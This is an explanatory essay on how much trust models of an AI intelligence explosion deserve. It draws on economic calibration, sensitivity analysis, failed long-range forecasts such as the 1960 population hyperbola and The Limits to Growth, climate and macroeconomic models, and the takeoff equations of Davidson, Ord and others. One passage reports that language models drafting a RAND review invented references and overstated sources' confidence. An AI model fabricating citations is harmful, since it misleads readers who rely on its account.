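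In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, published in the same issue of the journal, Hansen and Heckman (1996) questioned whether there was a ready supply of estimates to put into these models. The studies that produced the estimates often assumed an economic environment incompatible with that of the model they were used in. Hansen and Heckman wanted modelers to report routinely how uncertain their parameters were and how much the results depended on the specification. They thought calibration was better used to show other economists which numbers most needed measuring.

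The two sides disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Kydland and Prescott accept that if plausible values of a parameter give very different answers, economists should measure that parameter better before trusting the result. If the answer depends on the choice between competing theories, they want further tests of the theories. They had little confidence in using Thomas Cooley and Gary Hansen's model to evaluate monetary policy, partly because the answer depended on why people hold money.

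They also require "strong theory", meaning theory that has reliably answered a class of questions in the past. They say the growth theory behind their own model "fails spectacularly" when economists use it to explain economic development. Takeoff models don't meet this requirement, because nobody has used a theory of fully automated research to answer a question whose answer was already known. The thermometer works between 0 and 100 degrees because mercury expands almost evenly in that range. Calibrating it in ice water and boiling water, however carefully, wouldn't reveal that mercury freezes at about −39 degrees.

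### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's output depends on each input, but it can't show that the model is right. A local analysis changes one input slightly from a baseline, while a global analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together over their whole ranges.

If y = x₁x₂ and both inputs have a baseline of zero, changing either input alone leaves y at zero. Someone who varies one input at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. But if both inputs vary between −1 and 1, y can take any value from −1 to 1.

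Even some global measures miss this. The first-order index, a common one, is the share of the variance in y that x₁ explains on its own, averaging over x₂. If both inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average of y is zero whatever x₁ is, so the index is zero for x₁, and likewise for x₂. The total-effect index also counts what an input does in combination with others. Here it is 1 for each input, because all of the variance comes from their interaction.

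Takeoff models contain interactions of this kind. When the elasticity of substitution between automated researchers and experimental compute is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in either alone raises research output only from 1 to 1.98. Increasing both a hundredfold raises it to 100. An analyst who varied one input at a time would conclude that neither could double output.

In *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni use geometry to show how much one-at-a-time analysis leaves out. If the possible combinations of inputs fill a cube with the baseline at its center, changing one input at a time reaches only points within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. This misses the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. With two inputs, the ball is a circle in a square and covers 79 percent of the area. With ten inputs, it covers only 0.25 percent of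 the volume.

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli et al., 2020) argues that modelers should vary everything uncertain at once, including the mathematical relationships. It says that this often reveals much more uncertainty than they first claimed. It also warns against adding detail for its own sake, since every new parameter adds uncertainty. This is a problem for large takeoff simulations, in which modelers add equations for hardware, investment and automation to make the model more realistic.

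Leamer had asked economists for something similar in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983). He complained that they tried many versions of an analysis and published the one they liked. As an example, he took data from American states on whether executions deter murder and analyzed it under several sets of prior opinions about which variables the analysis had to include. Under some sets, every version showed deterrence, but under others the results ranged from strong deterrence to executions *increasing* the number of murders. Leamer concluded that the finding was too fragile to believe. He wanted authors to report the whole range, so that readers could see which opinions the result depends on. Like robustness across models, reporting the range can't test an assumption that every version shares.

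### When is a share of runs a probability?

Many simulations draw their parameters at random, run thousands of times and report how often an outcome occurred. Suppose that an intelligence explosion occurs whenever the returns ratio λ/β is above 1, and we know only that the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Treating all values in this range as equally likely is not a neutral choice, because the modeler could just as well do this for the logarithm of the ratio, or for β/λ, which lies between 0.4 and 2.

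| Quantity spread evenly over its range | Share of runs with an explosion |
|---|---|
| λ/β | 75% |
| Logarithm of λ/β | 57% |
| β/λ | 37.5% |

The equation and the limits are the same in every row, so the differences come from how the modeler sampled the inputs. A share of runs is a probability only if someone is prepared to defend the input distributions as their actual beliefs, including any tendency of the inputs to be high or low together. An exploratory model deliberately tries many assumptions, some far-fetched, to see what could happen and which policies would hold up. A count of runs from such a model reflects little more than how many far-fetched assumptions the modeler included.

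Even if the distributions are defensible, the probability is reliable only if the equations are correct. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 75 percent but thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the equation describes automated research. If it doesn't, the forecaster gives an explosion a 20 percent chance. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53. Running the model more times can't provide the 60 percent or the 20 percent.

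### False precision

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for policy analysis that makes exact predictions its assumptions can't support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's prediction that the American health care reform of 2010 would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate depended on how employers, insurers and patients would react to new rules, but the office gave no range. Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two studies reach exact but contradictory conclusions because they rely on conflicting strong assumptions. Takeoff models that give different dates for an explosion can easily have the same problem.

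Manski's remedy is to start with weak assumptions that most people accept, report the range of answers they allow, and then show how each stronger assumption narrows that range. For the capability model, the weak assumption might be that neither compute nor algorithms ever made the score worse. The yearly gain under a compute freeze would then be between 0 and 12 points. If we also assume that the year in which compute stood still was typical, the range narrows to a single value of 3 points.

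Officials often dislike ranges. Manski repeats a story that President Lyndon Johnson told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A government must eventually choose a single length for a pause, but it needs to see the range of estimates to choose one that would work tolerably well across it. Interval estimates can also be falsely precise. If a simulation gives a 90 percent interval of two to six years for takeoff, those limits are only as reliable as the distributions and equations that produced them.

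### Questions to ask of any model

- Which parameters did the modelers fit, and which did they borrow or guess?
- What did they fit them to? If the targets were judgments, a good fit shows only that the model agrees with the people who made them.
- What data were left over to test the model, and had the modelers already seen them when they chose the equations?
- Did the test take place under conditions like those that the policy or the takeoff would create?
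- Does anyone defend the reported percentages as their own beliefs?
- Which assumption did nobody vary? It is often part of an equation, such as a λ that stays constant forever, and so it doesn't appear in the list of parameters.

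## How have comparable models fared in other fields?

Nobody can yet check a takeoff model against a takeoff, but some long-range forecasts in other fields are now old enough to check, including one based on almost the same equation as takeoff models.

### The population hyperbola

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in *Science*. Most species compete harder as they multiply, but people can communicate and cooperate, so the three authors supposed that a larger human population would grow faster. Their equation was

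dN/dt = a N^(1+1/k)

where N is the number of people. This is Ord's version of the research equation with compute held fixed, except that N replaces A and 1/k replaces λ − β. The solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left until the singularity, the date at which N becomes infinite.

They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and a singularity at 2026.87 (Friday, 13 November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. The curve missed the estimates by about 7 percent on average, and the predicted date had seemed to become more stable over time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wanted governments to hold population constant, which at the time meant roughly halving the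 birth rate.

The formula then passed an out-of-sample test that lasted about thirty years. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and the predicted date.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
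|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

*End of the world in 2026?* shows that the curve and the data diverge around 2000. It also notes that a curve with a singularity around 2100 and k = 1.17 fits reasonably well, so curves of the same family can look acceptable with singularity dates more than seventy years apart.

Actual population growth had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula needed it to keep rising, to 14 percent a year by 2020, which is faster than human beings can reproduce. The formula rested on the assumption that people would always turn better technology into more people, because they had done so for a hundred generations. Then families in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Population data from before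 1958 could not have tested that assumption.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI might bring the loop back, because money could buy artificial researchers even if people have fewer children. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, also note that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. They were writing in October 2026, a month before the date on which world population had been predicted to become infinite. That prediction failed because people chose to have smaller families, which need not be a problem for software that can be copied. But other things could interrupt the new loop, such as a shortage of chips.

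### The Limits to Growth

Von Foerster and his coauthors left out resources, but a team at MIT made them central to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome. The report was based on a simulation called World3, which linked about 150 variables, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources. The team concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry.

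World3 grew out of a smaller model that the engineer Jay Forrester had presented in *World Dynamics* (1971). The economist William Nordhaus attacked that model in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships, and complained that none came from data or empirical studies. In a passage quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), he also doubted that anyone could forecast an economy 130 years ahead, and mocked Forrester's prediction of a 1990 peak in the world's material standard of living, which has risen a good deal since then.

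Forrester's defenders think Nordhaus's critique was unfair. In Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), the chemist Ugo Bardi points out that Nordhaus took one equation, for how births respond to material living standards, held everything else constant and compared the result with historical data in which food, crowding and pollution were also changing. Forrester replied in 1974 by running the whole model, which gave a relationship between income and births roughly like the observed one. Bardi also says that both teams calibrated their models to historical data to some extent, though they didn't show the data in their charts.

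The reply is right on the narrow point that an equation inside a simulation isn't a forecast by itself. But roughly reproducing a known relationship is also an easy test to pass. In *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (1983), Sterman, who works in Forrester's own tradition, calls historical fit a weak test that adds little if anything to confidence in a model. Allen's *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975) concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, had generally overstated the case for their model.

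A revised edition in 1992, *Beyond the Limits*, gives more dates to check. Its baseline scenario, as summarized in *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992), has food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40 percent over the next three decades. Industrial production per person would peak around 2010 and drop to about 5 percent of that level by 2100. Population would grow until about 2035 and then fall by more than half. Food and industrial production per person have both kept rising past their predicted peaks, and the date for the population peak hasn't arrived.

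Yet two researchers who compared the 1972 scenarios with later data found a fairly good match. Graham Turner (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 were closer to the standard run, which ends in collapse, than to scenarios with sweeping technological improvement or deliberate stabilization. Gaya Herrington (2021) found that data up to about 2020 best matched two scenarios, one with twice the original resources, which still ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which has declines but no collapse. She noted that the scenarios had only just begun to diverge. Both comparisons therefore mostly test the growth that all the scenarios share, and provide little evidence about the collapse.

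*The Limits to Growth* (1972) also stated that overshoot and collapse followed under every assumption tested, and *Beyond the Limits* (1992) that it was by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. But the runs shared a structure. Nordhaus found that in both editions the relationship between resource use and output did not change over time. The 1992 edition only moved it down, because the world was by then using fewer resources per unit of output. That trend would presumably continue, but the new version still kept the relationship fixed from then on.

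*Beyond the Limits* was also unclear about what its variables meant. It recommended an industrial output of $350 per person and said this was about South Korea's level, but South Korea's income per person was about $7,190. Dennis Meadows told Nordhaus that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. By Nordhaus's reckoning, that figure was still too low by a factor of 11, and "production of consumer goods" did not appear in the model.

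### Finding what drives a big model

Comparing a large simulation with a small model can show which assumption produces the result. *Understanding World Models* does this with simple models of population growth, and also gives an algorithm for finding a big model's dominant variable. Nordhaus uses a standard production formula instead:

Y = H L^0.6 R^0.1 T^0.1 K^0.2

Here Y is output, H technology, L labor, R the resources used each year, T land and K capital. Land is fixed, capital stays in proportion to output, and the world uses up a constant share μ of its remaining resources each year. If technology improves at rate h and population grows at rate n, income per person then grows at

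(h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

Suppose population grows by 1 percent a year and the world uses up half a percent of its remaining resources each year. Without technological progress, income per person shrinks by about 0.3 percent a year, and people gradually fall into poverty. With progress of 1 percent a year, income per person grows by about 0.9 percent. The dispute about collapse then depends on whether technological progress is above 0.25 percent a year, and economists had evidence on that.

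This isn't conclusive, because the exponents may not stay constant. Nordhaus points out that if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the slowest-growing input matters more and more over time, so resources that seem to be a minor drag today could become the main limit. The results of takeoff models also depend on how fast technology improves and how easily one input replaces another. Even a modeler with 150 equations doesn't know what the simulation depends on until they find its equivalent of the 0.25 percent threshold.

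### Climate physics and climate economics

Nordhaus went on to build DICE, a leading model of the economics of climate change. MacroBusiness reports that the economist Steve Keen has turned the old charge against him, saying this work isn't based on sound data either. Climate research is a useful comparison because it uses both physical and economic models, and their records are very different.

Zeke Hausfather and coauthors (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature that scientists had published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. A projection can fail because the physics was wrong or because the modelers misjudged future emissions. To separate the two, they also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases and other influences. For example, suppose a model projects 1.0 degree of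 warming from two units of forcing. If only 1.6 units occur and the world warms by 0.8 degrees, the projection was too high, but the model was right that each unit causes half a degree of warming. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

Takeoff modelers could likewise separate their guesses about future compute from their claims about what a given amount of compute will achieve. A forecast of AI capability combines the two. If export controls cut compute, the forecast can fail even if the claim is correct. It can also come true because errors in the guess and the claim cancel out. Publishing the claim separately would let others test it.

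Physical climate models have an advantage over takeoff models because they rest on laws, such as the conservation of energy, that will still hold in a warmer world. Nobody has an equally secure law for how research responds to effort. But climate models also use approximations, particularly for clouds, and their good record covers only the amount of warming seen so far.

Economists studying climate change combine equations for output, emissions and the damage done by warming in what they call integrated assessment models. GATE, a simulation of AI automation, is also called an integrated assessment model. Governments have used the climate versions to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Robert Pindyck answered "very little" and called the models "close to useless" for policy analysis.

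Pindyck had three complaints. The first was that modelers choose the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one, more or less arbitrarily. Damage worth $1,000 a century from now counts as $226 today at a rate of 1.5 percent, but as less than $8 at 5 percent. The second was that the equations for damage have no foundation in theory or data. For example, one equation might set the percentage loss of output at 0.25 times the square of the warming in degrees, and another at 0.0625 times the fourth power. Both give a loss of 1 percent at 2 degrees, but at 6 degrees the first gives 9 percent and the second 81 percent, and nobody has observed an economy at 6 degrees of warming. The third was that the models give no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem. He preferred plain, rough estimates of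 how likely and how bad a catastrophe might be.

John Weyant (2017) defended these models in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*. He valued them mainly for insights, such as which assumptions matter and how policies compare, and less for single numbers. He also distinguished the small models that weigh costs against benefits, which were Pindyck's main target, from more detailed ones that trace how energy and land use would have to change to meet a climate goal. A detailed model can compare two ways of reaching the same goal without a damage equation.

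Weyant's defense works for the uses he describes, but it does not justify estimates of the social cost of carbon, a single number that depends on the equations Pindyck criticized. As Parker argued, a model can be adequate for one purpose but not for another.

### Forecasting the economy

Macroeconomic models can be tested far more often than climate or takeoff models, because new data arrive every quarter. Many central banks use descendants of Kydland and Prescott's model, with statistically estimated parameters. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak (2010) tested a leading one on American inflation and growth. They gave the model only the data that forecasters had at the time, because statistical offices later revise their numbers and using the revised ones would have given the model an unfair advantage.

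The model forecast both inflation and growth very poorly, as did simple statistical methods and the staff of the Federal Reserve. Earlier studies had correctly found that forecasts from such models compare well with others, but this was less impressive than it sounded because the other forecasts were also bad.

Edge and Gürkaynak argued that forecasting success in calm times is a poor way to choose between models, so they did not conclude that the model was wrong. The period they studied was unusually calm. A central bank that is doing its job offsets any rise in inflation it can see coming, which leaves only surprises that no model can predict. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room's temperature so steady that an observer could learn almost nothing from a record of it about how the furnace works. A good model and a bad one would therefore both have forecast poorly in those years.

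Hendry (2020) argues that useful macroeconomic models must account for non-stationarity, the tendency of averages and other statistical properties of economic data to shift over time. Takeoff would be an extreme shift of this kind. Hendry adds that when forecasts fail, the theory behind them has often failed too.

### Choosing a policy without a best forecast

Governments have to act anyway, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a way of using models when nobody can say which one is right. Steven Bankes (1993) distinguished two ways of modeling. In consolidative modeling, the modeler puts everything known about a system into one model and uses it in place of the system. This works when enough is known to test the model properly. In exploratory modeling, the modeler tries many sets of assumptions without treating any of them as an accurate model of the system. Bankes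 complained that people often build exploratory models and then treat the results as if they came from consolidative ones.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) turned this into a method for choosing policies. It recommends generating a large set of plausible futures and looking for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them, even if it is the best choice in none. A useful measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy performs in a given future than the best available policy would have.

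A real analysis might use thousands of futures. The table below has three, with invented costs that cover both lost benefits and harm from AI. The regret is in parentheses.

| Policy | AI progress stays steady | Progress speeds up over several years | Progress speeds up within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cap on compute from the start | 30 (25) | 30 (10) | 35 (0) |
| Loose cap that tightens after a warning sign | 5 (0) | 20 (0) | 50 (15) |

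The strict cap is better only if progress speeds up within months. Its worst regret is 25, compared with 15 for the loose cap, so someone who wants to avoid large regrets would choose the loose one. The loose cap also has the lower average cost whenever the chance of a speed-up within months is below 40 percent, however the remaining probability is divided. An official who puts that chance at 5 percent and another who puts it at 35 percent can therefore agree on the loose cap.

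The next step is to find where the preferred policy does badly and try to repair it. The loose cap fails when progress speeds up too fast for the government to respond. Suppose better monitoring adds 1 to the cap's cost in every future but catches a rapid speed-up sooner, so that the cost in the last column falls to 43. The policy's regrets are then 1, 1 and 8. Lempert, Popper and Bankes favor adaptive policies like this, which state in advance what will change and what evidence will trigger the change. After each repair, the analyst searches for new futures in which the policy fails.

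The method still requires choosing assumptions. If we add a future in which no warning sign ever appears, with a loss of 90 under the loose cap and 35 under the strict cap, the loose cap's worst regret becomes 55. Monitoring doesn't help in that future, and the strict cap now looks safer. As discussed earlier, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a reason to take this future seriously. People who can't agree on probabilities may instead argue about which futures to include. That is usually a better argument, because engineers and officials can investigate the specific failure each future describes.

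### RAND's review of AI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues apply much of this thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They compare forecasting AGI to the early days of climate projection, when the stakes were high and few groups built models. They examine Davidson's takeoff model and Biological Anchors, a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the human brain. Nobody has systematically replicated either model or tried hard to find its flaws.

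The review therefore asks for institutions that would do so independently of the companies whose future they forecast. Outsiders would rerun the models and vary the key parameters. Other teams would build rival models with different structures, and "red teams" would construct scenarios in which a forecast fails. Someone would also keep a public comparison of each model's assumptions. The rival models matter most in light of *The Limits to Growth*, which ran its own model thousands of times without discovering what an economist showed with a formula.

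AI forecasters have also erred in the other direction, by predicting too little change. Sarma and colleagues cite an exercise that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and practiced forecasters predicted AI scores on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Both groups underestimated progress, though in the second year the AI experts improved while the practiced forecasters still guessed too low. These forecasts looked only one or two years ahead, so they don't show who is right about takeoff, but they are a reason not to discount every forecast of rapid progress.

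In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that policymakers use forecasts to structure scenarios. They want governments to prepare for a rapid advance in AI the way defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want conditional forecasts, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether a given policy would change that chance.

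The human researchers report that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review and sometimes invented references, gave outdated facts or overstated how confident a source was. The researchers corrected these errors. They describe the review as a synthesis of published work, so its agreement with the models it discusses is not additional evidence for those models.

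Its proposals include triggers for rethinking policy, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. A loose cap that tightens after a warning sign would need triggers like these. But Sarma and colleagues caution against making the response automatic, because experts dispute what a milestone means when it arrives and the right response depends on circumstances. They also observe that AI systems have already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and that none by itself led to a dramatic change in policy.

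## What does the simplest equation for an intelligence explosion establish?

Jones's research equation becomes a model of an intelligence explosion once software does all the research, which makes the workforce L equal to compute times efficiency. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of compute never changes, δ C^λ is a constant. Call it k:

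dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

Better software adds researchers, which raises the exponent by λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the exponent by β. If the two effects cancel, the exponent is 1 and A grows by the same percentage every year. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and the growth rate rises over time. Since β is positive, this happens exactly when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1.

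Suppose A starts at 1 and k is ln 2 (about 0.69) a year, so that A doubles every year when the exponent is 1.

| Exponent | First doubling takes | A after two years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.4 months | 3.7 | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | 4 | Never |
| 1.1 | 11.6 months | 4.4 | After 14.4 years |
| 1.2 | 11.2 months | 5.1 | After 7.2 years |
| 1.5 | 10.1 months | 10.6 | After 2.9 years |

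With an exponent of 1.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 10.1 months, the second 7.2 and the third 5.1, and the infinite series of doublings takes 2.9 years in total. In general, the total time is 1/(k(λ − β)).

The ratio λ/β therefore determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the singularity comes after 7.2 years. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but the exponent is 1.1 and the singularity comes after 14.4 years. The date can also depend heavily on which quantity r refers to. If β is 0.4, "r = 1.2" means a singularity after 7.2 years when r is the exponent, but after 18 years when r is the ratio.

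Compute appears only in k. If λ is 0.6, halving the stock of chips postpones the singularity from 7.2 years to 10.9 but doesn't change the exponent. In this equation, a shortage of chips can delay an explosion but never prevent one. This result assumes that research needs chips only to run the automated researchers, not to run experiments.

### From an equation to a probability

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how fast progress would become and how far it would go. Their scenario starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labor. Compute stays constant from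 then on, and nobody pauses to check that the work is safe.

They include compute for experiments by setting research input equal to L^α C^(1−α), where α is the importance of labor. The exponent of A becomes 1 + λα − β, and they define r as λα/β, which is a third meaning for the letter. Their median inputs correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2. Without α, r would be 2.4.

This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at 1. By their calculation, 900 times as much labor would then make software progress about 15 times as fast. In the earlier example, where the elasticity was 0.5, the same increase in labor would not quite double research output, so the scenario would begin with hardly any speed-up.

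Davidson and Houlden also add a ceiling on how good software can get. Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. They draw four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (their r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
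| Effect of parallel labor (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates fit into one year, and in 18 percent at least ten years do. These figures assume that half of recent progress came from software, so "three years of progress" means six years of software progress. The paper advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

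The chance that progress accelerates at all comes directly from the range for r. On the logarithmic scale used for r, 58 percent of the distance from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. The median of 1.2 comes from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, after five adjustments made partly by judgment.

In a single run of the model with median inputs, the headline result comes from the initial jump in speed. Software had been doubling about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days. Doublings get slightly shorter, reaching about 10 days at the ninth, and then lengthen as software approaches the ceiling. The first year contains about 26 doublings, up from four per year before the speed-up, and amounts to a little over three years of overall progress. If every doubling had taken 11 days, the year would have contained 32, so the feedback loop and the ceiling together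 reduce the result a little. Acceleration matters more for the claim about ten years of progress in one year, which Davidson and Houlden think requires both a distant ceiling and returns that stay favorable until software gets close to it.

The distance to the ceiling has the least evidence of any input. It combines an estimate of how much less efficiently AI trains than a person learns over a lifetime with a series of guesses, multiplied together, about how far an ideal method could beat the brain. For example, better coordination between copies might be worth a factor of 3 to 10, and a better learning algorithm a factor of 3 to 30. The product of all the high guesses came to 14 orders of magnitude, which was cut to 10, partly because some gains might have been counted twice.

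In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that it was more formal than its evidence justified, and that casual readers would see a simulation and assume that data supported its forecast of the explosion's size. Davidson replied that the model has only a few parameters, that he had examined them from several angles, and that precise mathematics lets other people change the assumptions and see what happens. He asked which details made the paper's predictions worse. But he agreed that lay readers easily overestimate the evidence behind such work, and he added warnings about guesswork.

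Davidson is right that the code makes the reasoning easier to check. Nobody could have found out from a bare guess of "three years in one" that the estimate depended mainly on the initial jump. The critic is also right that the simulation can't improve the guess about the ceiling. Someone who quotes the 57 percent without the table of inputs is using the paper as a chameleon model, despite its warnings.

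### Where the equation breaks down

Chan and colleagues use a similar equation in their supplement. Li and colleagues report the central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give a ratio of 1.386 and an exponent of 1.39. The two are almost equal because β is close to 1. A λ above 1 is unusual because it means that doubling research effort more than doubles the speed of progress. These estimates imply "infinite progress in finite time", which Chan and colleagues interpret as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

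On this reading, the equation is more informative about when an explosion would happen than about how far it would go. In the example with an exponent of 1.5, A reaches 100 after 2.6 years and a million about three and a half months later. If the equation held until A reached 100, the date it broke down would hardly depend on the value of A at that point. But an AI system that stalls at 100 times today's efficiency is very different from one that stalls at a million times, and the equation can't be used to predict which would happen. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data.

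The equation gives a single date because it assumes smooth progress. Li and colleagues suppose instead that improvements arrive at random times, and more often as A rises. Explosion still requires a returns ratio above 1, but its date is uncertain even if every parameter is known exactly. With the values from Chan and colleagues and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the smooth equation has its singularity after 16.65 months. If each random improvement doubles A, the middle 90 percent of dates runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months. If each improvement raises A by 1 percent, the range narrows to 15.5 to 17.9 months. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

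They also consider a company that moves some of its automated researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. If the diverted share keeps rising, reaching 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable, the singularity disappears and growth becomes exponential. They warn that safety research might still not keep up, because it has its own returns to effort.

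### Faster than exponential without a singularity

All these models make the speed of progress proportional to a power of A. Economists like this form because the exponent alone determines whether growth is slow, exponential or explosive. Ord asks how much of the result comes from the choice of this form.

He replaces the power with a general function, dA/dt = f(A). Growth eventually beats every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. A singularity requires more. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these steps:

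t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity

There is a singularity only if this sum is finite. For a power of A, any exponent above 1 makes it finite, so accelerating growth and a singularity always go together. For other functions they can come apart. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, but the sum is infinite, so A always stays finite. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is about 7 after one year, 170 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

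An equation like this could arise if each automated researcher benefits from the discoveries of all the others, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of their number. Ord concedes that the conditions are narrow, because they would fail if ideas also became even slightly harder to find. When A is 148, a 1 percent rise in A raises A log A by 1.2 percent, so a researcher who measured this would report an exponent of 1.2 and, using the standard equation, wrongly predict a singularity. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he counts a local exponent above 1 as some evidence for one.

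### The time around the loop

Ord's more damaging objection is that the standard equation lets an improvement feed back into research instantly. In practice, an AI system has to help design its successor, and the company has to train and deploy that successor before it can contribute to research. He calls the time one round takes the generation time.

The equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, has a singularity after exactly one year. If the improvements instead arrive once a year, each adding A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, and then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is enormously fast, but A is finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any function f, however steep, unless the rounds keep getting shorter.

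So the generation time has to approach zero, and quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Halving the length of each round is fast enough, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on are not, because their total grows without limit. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described a case of halving, in which AI takes over the work of improving computer chips and each doubling of chip speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the singularity comes after four years. If no round could be shorter than three months, the process would settle into doubling every three months, or 16-fold growth a year, with no singularity.

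Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. AI systems can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects these revisions to stop producing improvements unless the model itself changes. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at first, speed up as AI shortened each round, become exponential again at a much higher rate, and then level off.

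Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a delay between an improvement and its effect on the research workforce. In their smooth model, any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With the values from Chan and colleagues and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A would double about every 6.4 months, which is still much faster than exponential growth.

Davidson and Houlden addressed part of this problem in a variant of their model where some of the gains in software go toward shortening training runs, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results changed by no more than two percentage points. However, this variant assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs, and Ord objects that at some point they can't. A limit on further shortening might not matter much with the median inputs, because the pace rises by only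 about a sixth after the initial jump, but it could matter a great deal in simulations where ten years of progress happen in one.

An explosion without a singularity isn't necessarily harmless. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration afterwards, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. That may be fast enough to count as an explosion for most policy purposes, whether or not λ > β.

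### More researchers or better ones

The standard equation describes what Ord calls a "labour explosion", in which researchers become more numerous but no more capable. Even with unlimited computing efficiency, AI might be bad at tasks with no clear way to score the answers, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

A measure can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose A is the average number of tasks a system completes before making a mistake. At 90 percent reliability A is about 10, at 99 percent it is about 100, and at 100 percent it is infinite. A singularity in this measure would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

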